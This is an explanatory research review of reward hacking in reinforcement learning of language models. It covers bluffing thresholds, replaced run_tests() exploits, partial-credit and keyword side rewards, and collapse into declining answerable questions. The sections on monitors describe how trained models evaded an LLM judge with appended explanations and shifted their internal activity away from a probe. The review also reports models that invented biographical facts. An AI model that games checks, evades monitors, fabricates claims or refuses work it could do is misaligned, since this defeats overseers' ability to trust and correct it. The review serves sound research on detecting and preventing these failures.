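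$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-j}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{j}{n}(pr-b)$$

In a group of eight answers with two bluffs, *b* = 0.6 and *pr* = 0.57, a bluff gets +0.0225 on average and an attempt gets −0.0075. Changing the number of bluffs changes the sizes of these values but not their signs, as long as the group contains both kinds of answer.

The experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including this step would lower the threshold for one of their models from about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train with it.

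### Seven measured thresholds

The main experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language, because its answers are easy to generate and check. The model gets facts, rules and a goal, and decides whether the goal follows. To back up "underivable", it must list everything that does follow. The researchers set the reward for "derivable" without a valid proof at 0.6, so that this answer works like an unchecked CORRECT. Proofs are two levels deep in one version and three levels deep in a harder one. The researchers also "sharpened" each starting model by first training it with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists.

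The code task used two models, and a seventh condition let a model answer "I don't know" to grade-school math problems. In each condition, the researchers measured *p* before reinforcement learning, then trained at ratios on both sides of 1. Honesty is the share of held-out underivable goals or buggy programs that get the honest verdict. In the math condition, it is the share of problems that the model tries to answer. A run survives if honesty ends at 60 percent or higher, and collapses if it ends at 20 percent or lower.

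| Condition | *p* | Nearest ratio where all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio where all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
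| Math with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, so the simple comparison, which was not fitted to the results, was reliable in that range. Two conditions with ratios below 1 did not collapse, although the comparison predicts that they would. The seven conditions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because most entries rest on a single run and the range for code is too wide to locate a threshold.

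### Random pay with the same average

To test whether improvement explained the survivals below 1, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control they call the lottery. It gives an honest verdict reward *r* with probability equal to the starting model's *p*, whether or not the supporting list is valid. At the start, its expected reward is the same as the checker's, but a model that gets better at the task receives no extra reward.

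Nine pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold each had one run with the checker and an otherwise identical run with the lottery. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two ended between the cutoffs and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

The lottery alone doesn't cause collapse, since the lottery runs at ratios of 1.07 and 3.0 also survived. In those runs, 77 percent of attempts were valid at both the start and the end, while the matching checked runs reached 86 and 87 percent.

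A rising success rate could also mean that the model had stopped attempting the problems it usually failed. To check this, the researchers compared attempts from late in training, at a ratio of 0.95, with the starting model's record on the same problems. The share of valid attempts had risen by 12 percentage points, of which about 11 came from better work and about 1 from attempting easier problems.

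### Recoveries and a harder task that fell short

Honest solving and exploiting were closely matched only in a narrow range of starting ratios. With the checker on the two-level task, all runs that started at 0.80 collapsed. At 0.93, one of two runs survived. The other fell to 7 percent honest and had recovered to 35 percent when training ended at step 100. At 0.95, all four runs fell, to lows between 6 and 48 percent, and recovered to between 68 and 85 percent by step 160. By then *p* had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the current ratio at 1.06 or 1.07.

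None of the three runs on the three-level task at 0.92 recovered within 160 steps. The table tracks the percentage of honest verdicts in one matched pair of runs on each task.

| Run | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels at 0.95, checker | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
| Two levels at 0.95, lottery | 86 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three levels at 0.92, checker | 51 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 37 | 47 |
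| Three levels at 0.92, lottery | 51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The harder, three-level task needed about the same improvement as the two-level task. At 0.92 its success rate had to rise from 0.66 to 0.72, and the two-level task also needed about six points at 0.93. But by step 20, honesty had already fallen to between 37 and 51 percent on the harder task, compared with about 90 percent on the easier one. The attempts' success rate passed the required level between steps 20 and 40, when few honest verdicts remained. Honesty probably fell faster because the three-level model was less certain of its verdicts at the start, so more of its groups contained both kinds of answer and produced an update.

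The three runs had reached 20, 47 and 36 percent and were still rising when training stopped. They might have recovered with more training, so the result shows that recovery can be slow but doesn't show that it was impossible.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a model of the race. Like the equations above, it assumes that skill grows in proportion to the share of honest attempts, up to a ceiling. They fitted its constants only to runs outside the narrow band. For the two-level task, the model gave no chance of winning at 0.80, a 0.15 to 0.59 chance at 0.93, and near certainty at 0.95. Random variation in sampling affected the outcome at 0.93, where the two runs looked alike through step 30 and the eventual winner then fell further before recovering.

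Before the three-level runs at 0.92 finished, the researchers recorded their predictions that each checked run had a 4 to 13 percent chance of winning and that every lottery run would collapse. Both fit the outcome, although honesty fell faster than the model predicted.

Collapse changed the models' answers more than their internal distinction between derivable and underivable goals. A simple classifier, fitted to the two-level model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, still worked on the collapsed models. Given one goal of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time.

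*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trap in a maze, where a small network was trained to reach either a goal for a reward of 1 or an easy, safe square for a smaller reward. Whenever the safe square gave a reward of 0.3 or more, the network soon went only there. Useful learning required a safe-square reward below the network's current success rate, which is again the comparison of *s* with *k*. Arora and colleagues attribute the trap to updates that shrink as one outcome takes over, in proportion to the probability left for the others, much as the factor *e*(1 − *e*) does in the one-choice model.

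### Tasks on which the bluff is right

Half the programs in the code task are correct, and the right answer for those is CORRECT. Training on them makes CORRECT more likely, and part of that increase carries over to buggy programs, where answering CORRECT is a bluff. The comparison of *pr* with *b* does not account for this carryover.

To include it, let *h* be the chance that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. A program on which the model always gives the same verdict produces no push, so each program counts with weight *h*(1 − *h*). Let *W*ₜ be the total weight of the buggy programs and *W*ₒ that of the correct ones. On a correct program, answering BUGGY costs *c* on average. The coupling γ measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The total push toward BUGGY on buggy programs is then proportional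 to

$$W_t(\tilde p\,r-b)-\gamma W_o\,c$$

where *p̃* is the success rate calculated with the same weights. Dividing by *W*ₜ*b* shows that the push is positive when

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\gamma\,\frac{W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}$$

On code, both models started with a coupling near 1, so an update on either kind of program changed the verdict on both kinds almost equally. As a result, κ was about 0.9 to 1, and the initial threshold was a ratio of about 2.1, measured with the plain *p*. As the model comes to consistently label the correct programs CORRECT, *W*ₒ and κ shrink, and the threshold returns to 1.

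In a run between the two thresholds, honesty should therefore fall and then recover. On the two-level Datalog task at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, it fell from 99 percent to 84–94 percent, then rose to 94–98 percent. The drop was much larger on code. At 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen2.5-Coder called buggy fell from 66 percent to 0 by step 30, then reached 39 percent at step 100. Phi fell to 7 percent and was at 49 percent after 200 steps. Anyone who stopped these runs at step 30 would have concluded that the reward favored bluffing, although honest attempts earned 25 percent more on average.

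To test the explanation, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder at 1.25 on buggy programs alone. The dip disappeared, and at step 10 the model caught 92 percent of the bugs, versus 26 percent in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it also classified every correct program as buggy.

The same coupling also limits how large the reward for counterexamples can be. Above a certain ratio, the buggy programs push answers on correct programs toward BUGGY more strongly than the correct programs push them toward CORRECT. Based on the measured couplings, this limit is about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models. The table shows one run per model at ratios above and below it.

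| Model | Ratio | Correct programs called correct, before | After 100 steps | Buggy programs called buggy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2 | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 80% | 45% | 93% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 74% | 78% | 66% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 74% | 52% | 87% |

At a ratio of 3, a score that counted only detected bugs would have looked like success. On code, the ceiling is also so close to the initial threshold that almost no ratio avoids both the dip and the false alarms. The gap was wider on Datalog, where the predicted ceiling on the two-level task was near 4, above every ratio tested.

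### Pay generously, then cut

A model trained at a high ratio keeps making honest attempts and gets better at them, and its judgments about the other tasks stabilize. It should then keep solving tasks honestly at a lower ratio that would have led it to exploit the checker at the start of training. Bottman and Oblomkov propose reducing the reward for honest solutions once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

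They first trained the two-level model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, which raised *p* to 0.866. They then cut the reward to a level that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved model 1.06. Bluffs returned after the cut, reached about 8 percent of sampled answers, and fell below 2 percent by the last 20 steps. Honesty was at least 89 percent at every evaluation.

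When the generous phase used the lottery, *p* stayed at 0.76, and the same cut left the ratio at 0.93. During training under the checker, honesty then fell to 29 percent before recovering to 83 percent. The check during the generous phase avoided this dip, but the recovery suggests that the rule for when to cut is cautious.

On the three-level task, sharpening served as the generous phase and raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. The same rewards that gave a ratio of 0.92 for the starting model gave 1.07 for the sharpened model. Three runs from the sharpened model stayed at least 67 percent honest and ended between 78 and 82 percent. The three runs without a generous phase fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest before ending between 20 and 47 percent.

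The comparison is confounded because the sharpened model also had 200 extra steps of training. All three of its runs started from the same sharpened model, so they don't show how much the result depends on that first phase.

### "I don't know"

In the math condition, a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to every payment changes none of the advantages. Declining then pays λ for certain and a correct answer pays 1 + λ. Setting *pr*/*b* to 1 gives

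$$p(1+\lambda)=\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The threshold penalty is 2.34 for the starting model, a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters that got 70.1 percent of its answers right. The sure option here is to respond "I don't know", which is honest in principle, but after collapse the model gives that response even to questions it could have answered.

After 100 steps, the model declined at most 3 percent of problems when the penalty was 0.25 or 0.8 times the threshold. When the penalty was four times the threshold, the model declined at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training.

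At 1.25 times the threshold, a ratio of 0.94, the model still answered 94 percent of questions. Answering was worthwhile at this penalty once accuracy passed 75 percent, and accuracy did so within 40 steps. At the harshest penalty, accuracy rose to 77 and 80 percent in the two runs, but answering was worthwhile only above 90 percent, and answers stopped between steps 40 and 80. These outcomes fit the race, though the researchers ran no lottery here to confirm it.

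The model's general tendency to answer or decline mostly outweighed differences between problems. If it had compared *s* with *k* on each problem, it would have answered easy problems and declined hard ones. It did this to some extent at 1.25 times the threshold, where it declined 11 percent of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight and 1 percent of the rest. But at low penalties it answered most problems on which declining would have earned more reward, and at the highest penalty it declined even those it could always solve.

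Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, saw a slower recovery on logic puzzles with the same kind of reward. With a penalty of 10, their 1.7-billion-parameter model declined to answer 97 percent of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10 percent by step 300, while it kept declining more than 95 percent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise in declining as the model learning where to decline. The race could also explain it, if accuracy on the easier puzzles improved in time. A lottery control could distinguish the two explanations.

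### From bluffs to exploited tests

Applying these bluffing results to exploited coding tests is a large extrapolation. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and chose the payments so that many runs would start near the threshold. Ordinary test exploitation doesn't involve payments tuned this way, since an exploit and a solution earn the same reward. If an exploit passes nine times in ten and the model solves a task six times in ten, the ratio is 0.67, below the 0.80 at which every run on the two-level task collapsed. At *s* = 0.05, the ratio is about 0.06.

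The models also knew how to bluff from the start, because bluffing only required giving one of the two verdicts they had learned to give. A model may first have to discover by chance that it can replace run_tests(), which gives honest success more time to overtake that exploit in expected reward.

Tasks where the bluff is correct pull the model toward bluffing. Something roughly similar may have happened when Deng and colleagues put easy tasks first. Correct answers that also contained a harmful run_tests() may have made exploitation start earlier.

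Experiments on exploited tests do show signs of a race between honest solving and exploitation. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems while letting them rewrite run_tests(). In the first ten or so steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They then went back to honest solving until about step 25, but solved few problems. When they returned to rewriting the tests, they used print statements that couldn't fail, and exploitation became dominant. Both models followed this sequence in all five repeats.

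When trained on easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. Wu and Tang then kept the same problems but limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 of the 256 sampled. Both models returned to the exploit sooner when the limit was lower. This suggests that the number of rewarded honest solutions matters apart from the difficulty of the problems. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of improvement, because removing correct answers from an update removes both what the model would learn from them about solving problems and their immediate effect against the exploit.

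These runs also differ from the bluffing experiments in that the exploit improved. The reward for bluffing never changed, but the models' rewritten tests mostly failed at first and later passed reliably. In a coding run, *k* can therefore rise along with *s*, and honest solving may have to overtake an exploit that is also improving.

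## Rewards that are not simply pass or fail

The usual argument is based on a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Many training setups instead give partial credit to a program that passes some of the tests, penalize exploits that a monitor catches, or reward a model for admitting that it can't do a task. These changes shift the difficulty at which exploiting overtakes solving in expected reward, and under some rewards solving and exploiting aren't competing options.

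### What each kind of attempt earns

Suppose a failed honest attempt earns partial credit *g* on average. A monitor, meaning a second program or model that looks for exploits, catches an exploit with probability δ. A caught exploit loses its pass and costs *c*. Declining the task earns *a*. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{honest: } s+(1-s)g,\qquad \text{exploit: } (1-\delta)k-\delta c,\qquad \text{decline: } a$$

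An honest attempt and an exploit earn the same when

$$s=\frac{(1-\delta)k-\delta c-g}{1-g}$$

The table uses an exploit with *k* = 0.9 and a monitor that catches three exploits in ten.

| Reward scheme | An exploit earns | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, no monitor | 0.90 | *s* = 0.90 |
| Partial credit of 0.2, no monitor | 0.90 | *s* = 0.88 |
| Caught exploits earn nothing | 0.63 | *s* = 0.63 |
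| Caught exploits cost 1 | 0.33 | *s* = 0.33 |
| Caught exploits cost 1, partial credit of 0.2 | 0.33 | *s* = 0.16 |
| Caught exploits cost 3 | −0.27 | none |

Partial credit alone makes little difference when the exploit is reliable. A penalty of 1 for each exploit the monitor catches lowers the crossing point from 0.9 to 0.33, even though the monitor misses seven exploits in ten.

That result depends on which exploits the monitor misses. If it catches 30 percent of the exploits of each kind, every kind becomes less rewarding. If it always catches three kinds in ten and never catches the other seven, those seven still earn 0.9 and their crossing point stays at 0.9. Training then moves the model toward those seven.

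### Partial credit

The obvious way to give partial credit for code is to reward the share of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this with all-or-nothing reward on three models and found no reliable gain. For example, Qwen3-4B solved 44.2 percent of test problems in one try after training with partial credit and 46.4 percent after training with all-or-nothing reward.

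One study found that a program that passes more tests isn't necessarily closer to a solution. One task was to compute, for each cell in a grid, the product of all the other cells. A brute-force answer passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time, and scored higher than an answer that used a better method but had a bug. On 392 tasks, a language model sorted the wrong answers into those that a small fix would repair and those that used the wrong method, ran too slowly or were fitted to the tests. On 116 of the 318 tasks with both kinds, an answer that a small fix wouldn't repair got the highest score. Partial credit can therefore reward shortcuts as well as progress toward a correct solution.

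Partial credit can also create a new exploit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training a model to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running without an error but giving wrong output. The model often wrote a program, labeled as a draft, that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". A real attempt that fails also gets 0.2, but only if it runs without an error. If half of these failed attempts crash, printing "0" has the higher expected reward on tasks that the model solves less than about 11 percent of the time.

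In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried partial credit with the run_tests() loophole. Exploitation took over slightly later, but the delay was small enough to be due to chance, and the final amount of exploitation was the same. The first exploits did get a smaller advantage, probably because partial credit raised the group average.

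### Paying a model to decline

Rewarding the model for declining gives it an alternative to cheating on tasks it can't do. If *a* is 0.4 and the penalty for a caught exploit is 1, declining earns more than the exploit at every difficulty. But it also earns more than an honest attempt on any task that the model solves less than 40 percent of the time. The model then misses the solutions it would have found on those tasks, along with the practice that would have raised *s*.

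The damage can spread to tasks that the model nearly always solves. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions, with a reward for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and nothing for declining. They mixed easy and hard questions so that always answering would earn a negative average reward. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

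In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000, so the change came from the reward on those questions. Declining them had earned more reward, and this behavior carried over to the easy questions. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer often led models to decline every question, much as the harshest penalty did in *Honesty Is a Race*. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) try to prevent this with a penalty of 1 for declining a question that has an answer. This requires knowing in advance which questions have answers. For coding tasks, a developer would have to separate the hard tasks from the impossible ones before training.

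### Penalties for replacing run_tests()

Wong and colleagues' main experiments penalized exploits of the run_tests() loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on 992 LeetCode problems and ran each setting ten times. The model solved about 20 percent of the problems at the start. As in Deng and colleagues' runs, a pass earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. They counted a run as hacked if exploits came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model's answers degenerated until it solved fewer than half as many problems as before training. Without a monitor, all ten runs were hacked.

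In these runs, the penalty for a caught exploit was subtracted from its reward for passing. A penalty of 3 left a reward of 0.5, the same as for an honest failure that compiles, which corresponds to *c* = 0 in the formula. A penalty of 1.5 left a reward of 2, so a caught exploit still earned more than an honest failure. It isn't surprising that penalties of this size failed to reduce exploitation.

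The monitor also raises false alarms, which reduce the reward for honest work. To study accuracy by itself, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. With a 90-percent-accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, they calculate that an exploit earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The honest figure assumes a 35 percent success rate, the average at the point when exploitation usually began. The other rows below use the same arithmetic, assuming that exploits always pass and that all honest code compiles.

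| Monitor accuracy | An exploit earns | An honest attempt earns at *s* = 0.35 | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | *s* = 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | *s* = 0.2 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | *s* = 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | *s* = 1 |

A monitor that guesses at random does not move the crossing point, because it penalizes honest and hacked attempts equally often. With the 90 percent monitor, the crossing point equals the model's starting success rate, and honest work earns more expected reward than exploiting the checker as the model improves. More accurate simulated monitors led to fewer hacked runs.

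### Monitors that the model can learn to evade

Real monitors did worse than expected from their accuracy. Wong and colleagues tested a language-model judge (Qwen3 235B) and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The trained model still hacked the reward in most runs with either monitor. Honest performance ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

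Before training, the judge classified 86 percent of test answers correctly but caught only 67 percent of exploits. Its overall accuracy was higher because it was right about most of the other answers. At those rates the crossing point is about *s* = 0.36, so even before the model learned to evade the judge, the penalty left exploits and honest attempts with almost the same expected reward.

The pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as the number of exploits it misses. By the same calculation, the simulated 70 percent monitor has a worse crossing point of 0.6, yet it did at least as well in training as the judge and the probe. Its errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn, as with the random checker errors discussed earlier. The judge, however, missed slightly more exploits when an explanation followed the code, and such explanations rose from 5 percent of exploits in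 unmonitored runs to 29 percent in runs with the judge. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5 to 21 percent.

With the probe, the model first adopted exploits that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe gave low scores to exploits it would have caught before. A probe trained on exploits from three earlier runs worked much better. It prevented all exploitation when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed exploitation in new runs, but the model's internal activity still shifted away from what the probe could detect.

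The model also solved more test problems after training with a stronger judge. It solved 19.4 percent after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7 percent with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges were about equally accurate before training.

Larger penalties suppressed more exploitation, but when the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a pass, 40 percent of runs degenerated. In one of these runs, the model returned its input unchanged. This output compiled, earned most of the 0.5 points and drew almost no penalty, so declining the task had in effect become the option with the highest reward.

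The size of a penalty may also matter less under standard GRPO than the formula implies. Che and colleagues prove that if only one answer in a group earns a nonzero reward, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of that reward's size. In a group of eight, a lone reward of −3 gives the same advantage as a lone reward of −1, which is −2.65.

Their proof concerns lone answers among refusals, but the arithmetic is the same for a lone exploit among honest failures that earn 0. In the example with *k* = 0.9 and δ = 0.3, the exploit passes uncaught 63 percent of the time and the monitor catches it 30 percent of the time. Its average advantage is 2.65 × (0.63 − 0.30), or about +0.87, whatever the penalty. Raising *c* to 3 makes the exploit's expected reward negative, but training on a very hard task would still make the exploit more common. Without the division, the larger penalty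 would make it less common.

### Removing exploits from the update

A developer can leave flagged answers out of the update instead of penalizing them. Wong and colleagues call this screening. When they tried it with perfect labels, so that no successful exploit contributed any reward, four of the ten runs were still hacked.

The exploit spread through the answers that screening left in, because the labels covered only exploits that passed without a correct solution. Some correct solutions also replaced run_tests(), and rewarding them for being correct reinforced the replacement code too. Screening gives a true exploit an advantage of zero, so nothing counteracted the habit, whereas a penalty would have. This is direct evidence that an exploit can spread even when exploiting never earns a reward, so comparing *s* with *k* can't explain it.

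Screening did have one benefit with probes. The model's internal activity no longer shifted away from the probe, because caught exploits produced no signal about how to avoid the probe, but the model could still use exploits that the probe missed.

### Easier training tasks

Wong and colleagues also replaced the standard training problems with an equal number of easier ones, of which the starting model solved 49 percent instead of 20. Without a monitor, 60 percent of runs on the easier set were hacked, compared with all runs on the standard set. Exploitation began about 70 steps later on average, and the final models solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the lower hacking rate wasn't just a result of ending the runs too early.

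These results support the usual argument that harder tasks lead to more exploitation, but they don't show a crossing. A replaced run_tests() passes nearly every time when the model writes it correctly, so *k* was probably still well above 49 percent. In the runs where the model kept solving tasks honestly, the more likely reason is that correct answers became common first and left the exploit too rare to spread.

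Another of their experiments does place the two sets of tasks near a crossing. The model answered patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Matching a physician's answer earned 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. The researchers call agreement a suboptimal way to earn reward, which is true for a model that knows the answers, but this model matched the physician only about 25 percent of the time on the training questions. A model that can't tell good suggestions from bad ones could earn about 0.75 on average by always agreeing.

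One set of changes combined easier questions, which had a 56 percent success rate, with a more sensitive monitor and either screening or a stronger judge. Together, they cut agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Only part of this reduction in agreement should be credited to the easier questions, since the other changes were made at the same time.

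### Rewards that honest work can also earn

Some exploits take the place of a solution, such as an answer that replaces run_tests() and returns 0. Others can accompany honest work. If a judge gives a bonus for certain words (a side reward), the model can include them and still answer the question well.

Prime Intellect built an experiment around one. The model wrote short texts under explicit rules. For a text on the benefits of exercise, for example, it had to write exactly five sentences, use no commas and include "energy" at least twice. The visible reward measured how well the text followed the rules. A hidden reward, never mentioned in the prompt, was 1 if the text contained a keyword such as "silver" and 0 otherwise. With *w* as the weight on the hidden part, the total was

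$$(1-w)\times\text{visible}+w\times\text{hidden}$$

If "silver" breaks none of the rules, including it adds *w* to the reward of any text, good or bad, so one text can both solve the task and exploit the checker. In the one-choice model, the log-odds of using the keyword would rise at a rate of *e*(1 − *e*)*w*, which doesn't depend on how hard the visible task is.

### Rare keywords

To measure the effect of starting frequency, Prime Intellect dropped the rules and asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded one word and lasted 100 steps.

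| Keyword | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100 and was still rising. The three lowest starting rates correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so their true values are quite uncertain.

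Starting out rare slowed the keywords less than the one-choice model predicts. "Copper" started at a fifth of the rate of "Midnight", so it should have taken about five times as long, but it took two and a half times as long. This may be because common optimizers rescale their steps, so a weak signal can still change the model being trained quickly when no other signal is competing with it.

A side reward can also change the rest of the model's output. The word "copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key, and rewarding it barely affected other words. But rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, apparently because the model switched to a different kind of story.

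### Fastest at both ends of difficulty

In the difficulty experiment, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how the rules counted toward the visible reward. The rows are ordered roughly from the easiest version to the hardest.

| What the visible reward required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of texts contain the keyword |
|---|---|---|
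| The easiest rule only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Seven rules, averaged | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |
| All rules, averaged | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Every rule at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |

The keyword spread fastest when the model could not solve the visible task, but it also spread quickly when the model had already mastered the task. It spread most slowly at moderate difficulty. This contradicts the claim that exploitation rises steadily with difficulty, since making a very easy task somewhat harder delayed the exploit.

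Prime Intellect attributes the pattern to competing gradients. Differences in the visible reward account for most of each update while the model can still get better at following the rules. When every text follows the rules, or none does, only the keyword makes one text's reward differ from another's. The effect of a side reward therefore depends on which part of the total can still improve.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce this kind of competition. Suppose one text in a group of eight contains the keyword and *w* is 0.1. If all eight have the same visible reward, the keyword text gets an advantage of 2.65. If visible rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the keyword, the keyword adds about 0.48 to the advantage. The same hidden reward therefore has more than five times as much influence when the visible reward does not vary.

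The competition doesn't explain every row. The visible reward improved more with all the rules averaged than with seven, yet the keyword spread sooner. Perhaps the model got so close to the maximum that it could barely improve further. Chance may also have played a part, because the table gives a single number per setting. In a separate set of runs, the version with no added instructions took 64 steps, which suggests that gaps of a few steps mean little.

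In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The rule was meant to conflict with the exploit, but the keyword spread more readily. Prime Intellect attributes this to the rule capping the visible reward, because so many ordinary words contain a "v". It also follows that a text with "have" or "over" in it had already broken the rule, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty.

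### Why either-or exploits behave differently

Exploits that replace honest work don't spread fast on easy tasks, unlike exploits that are added to it. On a task that the model always solves, adding a keyword still raises the reward, but replacing the solution with an exploit can't. If the exploit sometimes fails, it earns less than the solution, and training makes it rarer. Only the result for unreachable tasks applies to both kinds of exploit, because the honest part of the reward gives the model nothing to learn from on those tasks.

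The evidence is also narrow. The difficulty experiment used one small model, 100 training steps and an arbitrary keyword that a program could detect without error. A larger model might keep improving at the visible task for longer, and the reward from that task would then compete more with the side reward.

Wong and colleagues' third experiment shows how a side reward can displace honest work when the model can't earn the rewards for both. Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of factual claims, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. The loophole was that the number of claims had double weight. A model that knew enough could have raised every part of its reward by adding true claims, but Qwen3-4B invented dates, names and places instead.

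| | Detail | Share of claims supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Trained with double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The inventing model gets a higher total than the model trained with equal weights under both the double-weight and the equal-weight reward. With equal weights, the three scores add up to 1.46 for the inventing model and 1.40 for the other. The weights changed which part of the reward improved first, and only training with the double weight produced the inventing model.

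An improved judge cut the rate of invented biographies by 86 percentage points, while the original judge had no effect. The share of supported claims recovered to 0.32, but the model reached 0.49 when trained without the loophole.
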